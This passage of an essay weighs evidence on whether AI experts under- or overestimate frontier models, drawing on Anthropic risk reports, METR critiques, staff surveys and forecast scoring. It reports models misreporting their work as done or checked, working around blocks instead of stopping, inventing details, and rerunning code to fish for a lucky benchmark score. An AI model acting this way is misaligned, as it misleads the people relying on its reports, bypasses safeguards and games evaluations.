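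METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, made these criticisms among others:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
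- The survey opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs to the safety decision. The table with the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk. They may have felt more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

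One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

Sixteen people is also a very small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random and all 16 had clearly said no, as many as 17 percent of its technical staff could have disagreed without making that result surprising.

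METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate this kind of research, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had done so. The criticism still matters because most of the flaws would make the model look weaker than the staff thought it was. Experts may seem to dwell on failures partly because they were answering a question worded to rule something out.

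Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview, the much stronger model it announced in April. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of improvements to its tools. Five of 16 had initially given such answers about Opus 4.6. The share may have stayed about the same because people's standards rose along with the model, or because the model improved mainly at things that hadn't been limiting it. The surveys were too small, and their wording too different, to tell which.

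### 886 ordinary uses

Claude Mythos 5 beat Anthropic's top human thresholds on all but one of the company's automated research tasks. Anthropic still judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff. To show why, the company searched 886 everyday uses of the model for mistakes that a competent employee would not make.

| Problem | Number of the 886 uses | Share |
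|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented important details | 3 | 0.3% |

In one case, a user asked Claude to monitor a change to a live system. Claude reported no errors, but it was searching for one kind of error while 77,000 of another kind occurred. In another case, it wrote that a security flaw existed, based on a test it had never run.

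These are serious failures, but together they affected at most 73 of the 886 uses, or about 8 percent. Another Claude searched for them and may have missed subtle mistakes. The table also covers only the groups from which Anthropic chose its published examples. But when the company picked research and engineering sessions of about average value, it described most of them as largely successful.

Even people inside an AI company, then, do not see mostly failures in their ordinary work. Anthropic also reports that its staff corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often over a year. If staff had moved on to harder tasks as fast as Claude improved, that rate would have stayed about the same. Staff probably avoid giving Claude tasks they expect it to fail, so these figures may overstate its ability.

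The selection effect is therefore likely to be strongest among people whose job is to find weaknesses, and among researchers like Howard who try things nobody has done. Even one person's view can change from day to day. An Anthropic employee wrote that on good days it seems that "everything is automated and better and faster than I ever will be," but that on other days everything breaks and they don't understand why.

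### Feeling faster than they are

People who work with models can also overrate them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

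Developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer when they could use it.

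The tools in that trial are out of date. A follow-up suggested that AI was now speeding developers up, but many of them no longer wanted to work without it and held back tasks where they expected it to be useful. METR therefore considered the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. The original trial still shows that self-assessments can be wrong, since its developers worked with AI every day and remembered it as more helpful than it was. METR cites its experience with such trials as a reason to distrust Anthropic's staff survey too.

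The estimates from within Anthropic also measure different things. In the February survey of 16 staff, the median respondent reported a 100 percent productivity gain, or twice the output. In the same month the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*. Both could be right, because by Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of between a quarter and a third of the work, with the rest unchanged, makes the whole 15 to 20 percent faster.

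Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its report on Mythos Preview, where it expects that doubling the pace of AI progress would take far more than doubling individual productivity. With Mythos 5, it found that the acceleration was still well short of doubling that pace, and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment.

A company that sells coding models has a commercial reason to publicise large gains in productivity. It also has a reason to find that its models fall below a safety threshold, because crossing one brings extra obligations. Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself mostly describes successes, while its safety reports collect failures to show what the models can't do. Both kinds of document are selective samples of what its staff see. However, Anthropic did publish the extra risk report that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold,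 and said that the decision had been hard.

### Forecasts that were too slow

If seeing failures made experts underestimate AI, their forecasts should have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months.

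The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted something like this. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025.

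Todd also did badly on this question, giving AI a 7 percent chance of success by the end of 2027. The forecast was low partly because Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having novel insights. Models progressed from hard exam questions to famous open problems much sooner than that belief suggested, though it was reasonable and many people who study discovery still hold a version of it.

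These errors fit the theory that experts dwell on flaws, but Todd's scores also give evidence against it. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public both underestimated progress more than AI experts did, though most of them presumably see far fewer failed experiments. If seeing failures were the main cause of low forecasts, the experts should have underestimated progress the most.

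Todd traces his own low forecasts to two simpler mistakes. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he extended benchmark scores in a straight line. A rise from 10 to 20 percent about doubles the odds that a model solves a problem, just as a rise from 2 to 4 percent does, so someone who expects a score of 10 percent to rise only to 12 will forecast much too little progress.

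Forecasters haven't always been so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts in another survey with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60 percent, and the result was 72.6. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasts were easier because they covered a shorter period, but the two clear errors were again underestimates.

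Most of these forecasts were about benchmarks, where models do especially well. Todd and most forecasters also expected, correctly, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the wider economy. An expert could therefore have expected test scores to rise much more slowly than they did and still have been fairly accurate about how soon AI would transform other people's work.

### What people at the limit can see

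The failure rate that the developer in the example sees is misleading, but she knows better than anyone where the model's limit is. When the limit reaches 90, she can describe the tasks between 90 and 100 in detail, while someone who tries tasks at random will only occasionally encounter one. If those tasks include recognising that a result is wrong, or that a project is pointless, counting them greatly understates their importance to science.

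This is roughly how Anthropic defended its judgment of Mythos Preview. It conceded that the judgment was hard to justify to outsiders, because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test. The company based its judgment on daily use. In one session, after optimising some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in search of a lucky measurement. The model called this "pure grind" in its notes, but a lucky measurement would have raised its score on a benchmark that recorded only the best time.

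Other testers have found similar limits. METR tested Mythos 5 on some of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved several that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave too much weight to the wrong information. Epoch AI's staff, who rejected every submission in their own tests, also found that judgment was the models' main weakness in research.

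Anthropic had experts work with Mythos 5 on difficult design problems in biology. They described it as the strongest model they had evaluated. It reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered novel. It also sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. When it went beyond the literature, the experts needed their own knowledge to tell its promising ideas from speculation.

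This agreement between mathematically minded testers, working engineers and biologists is harder to dismiss than one researcher's bad experience. It doesn't mean that the limits will last, and the forecasts suggest that experts often expect progress too late. Reviewers can also be right about what a model usually does and still miss occasional successes like that of the Mythos 5 agent that noticed the ART repeats.
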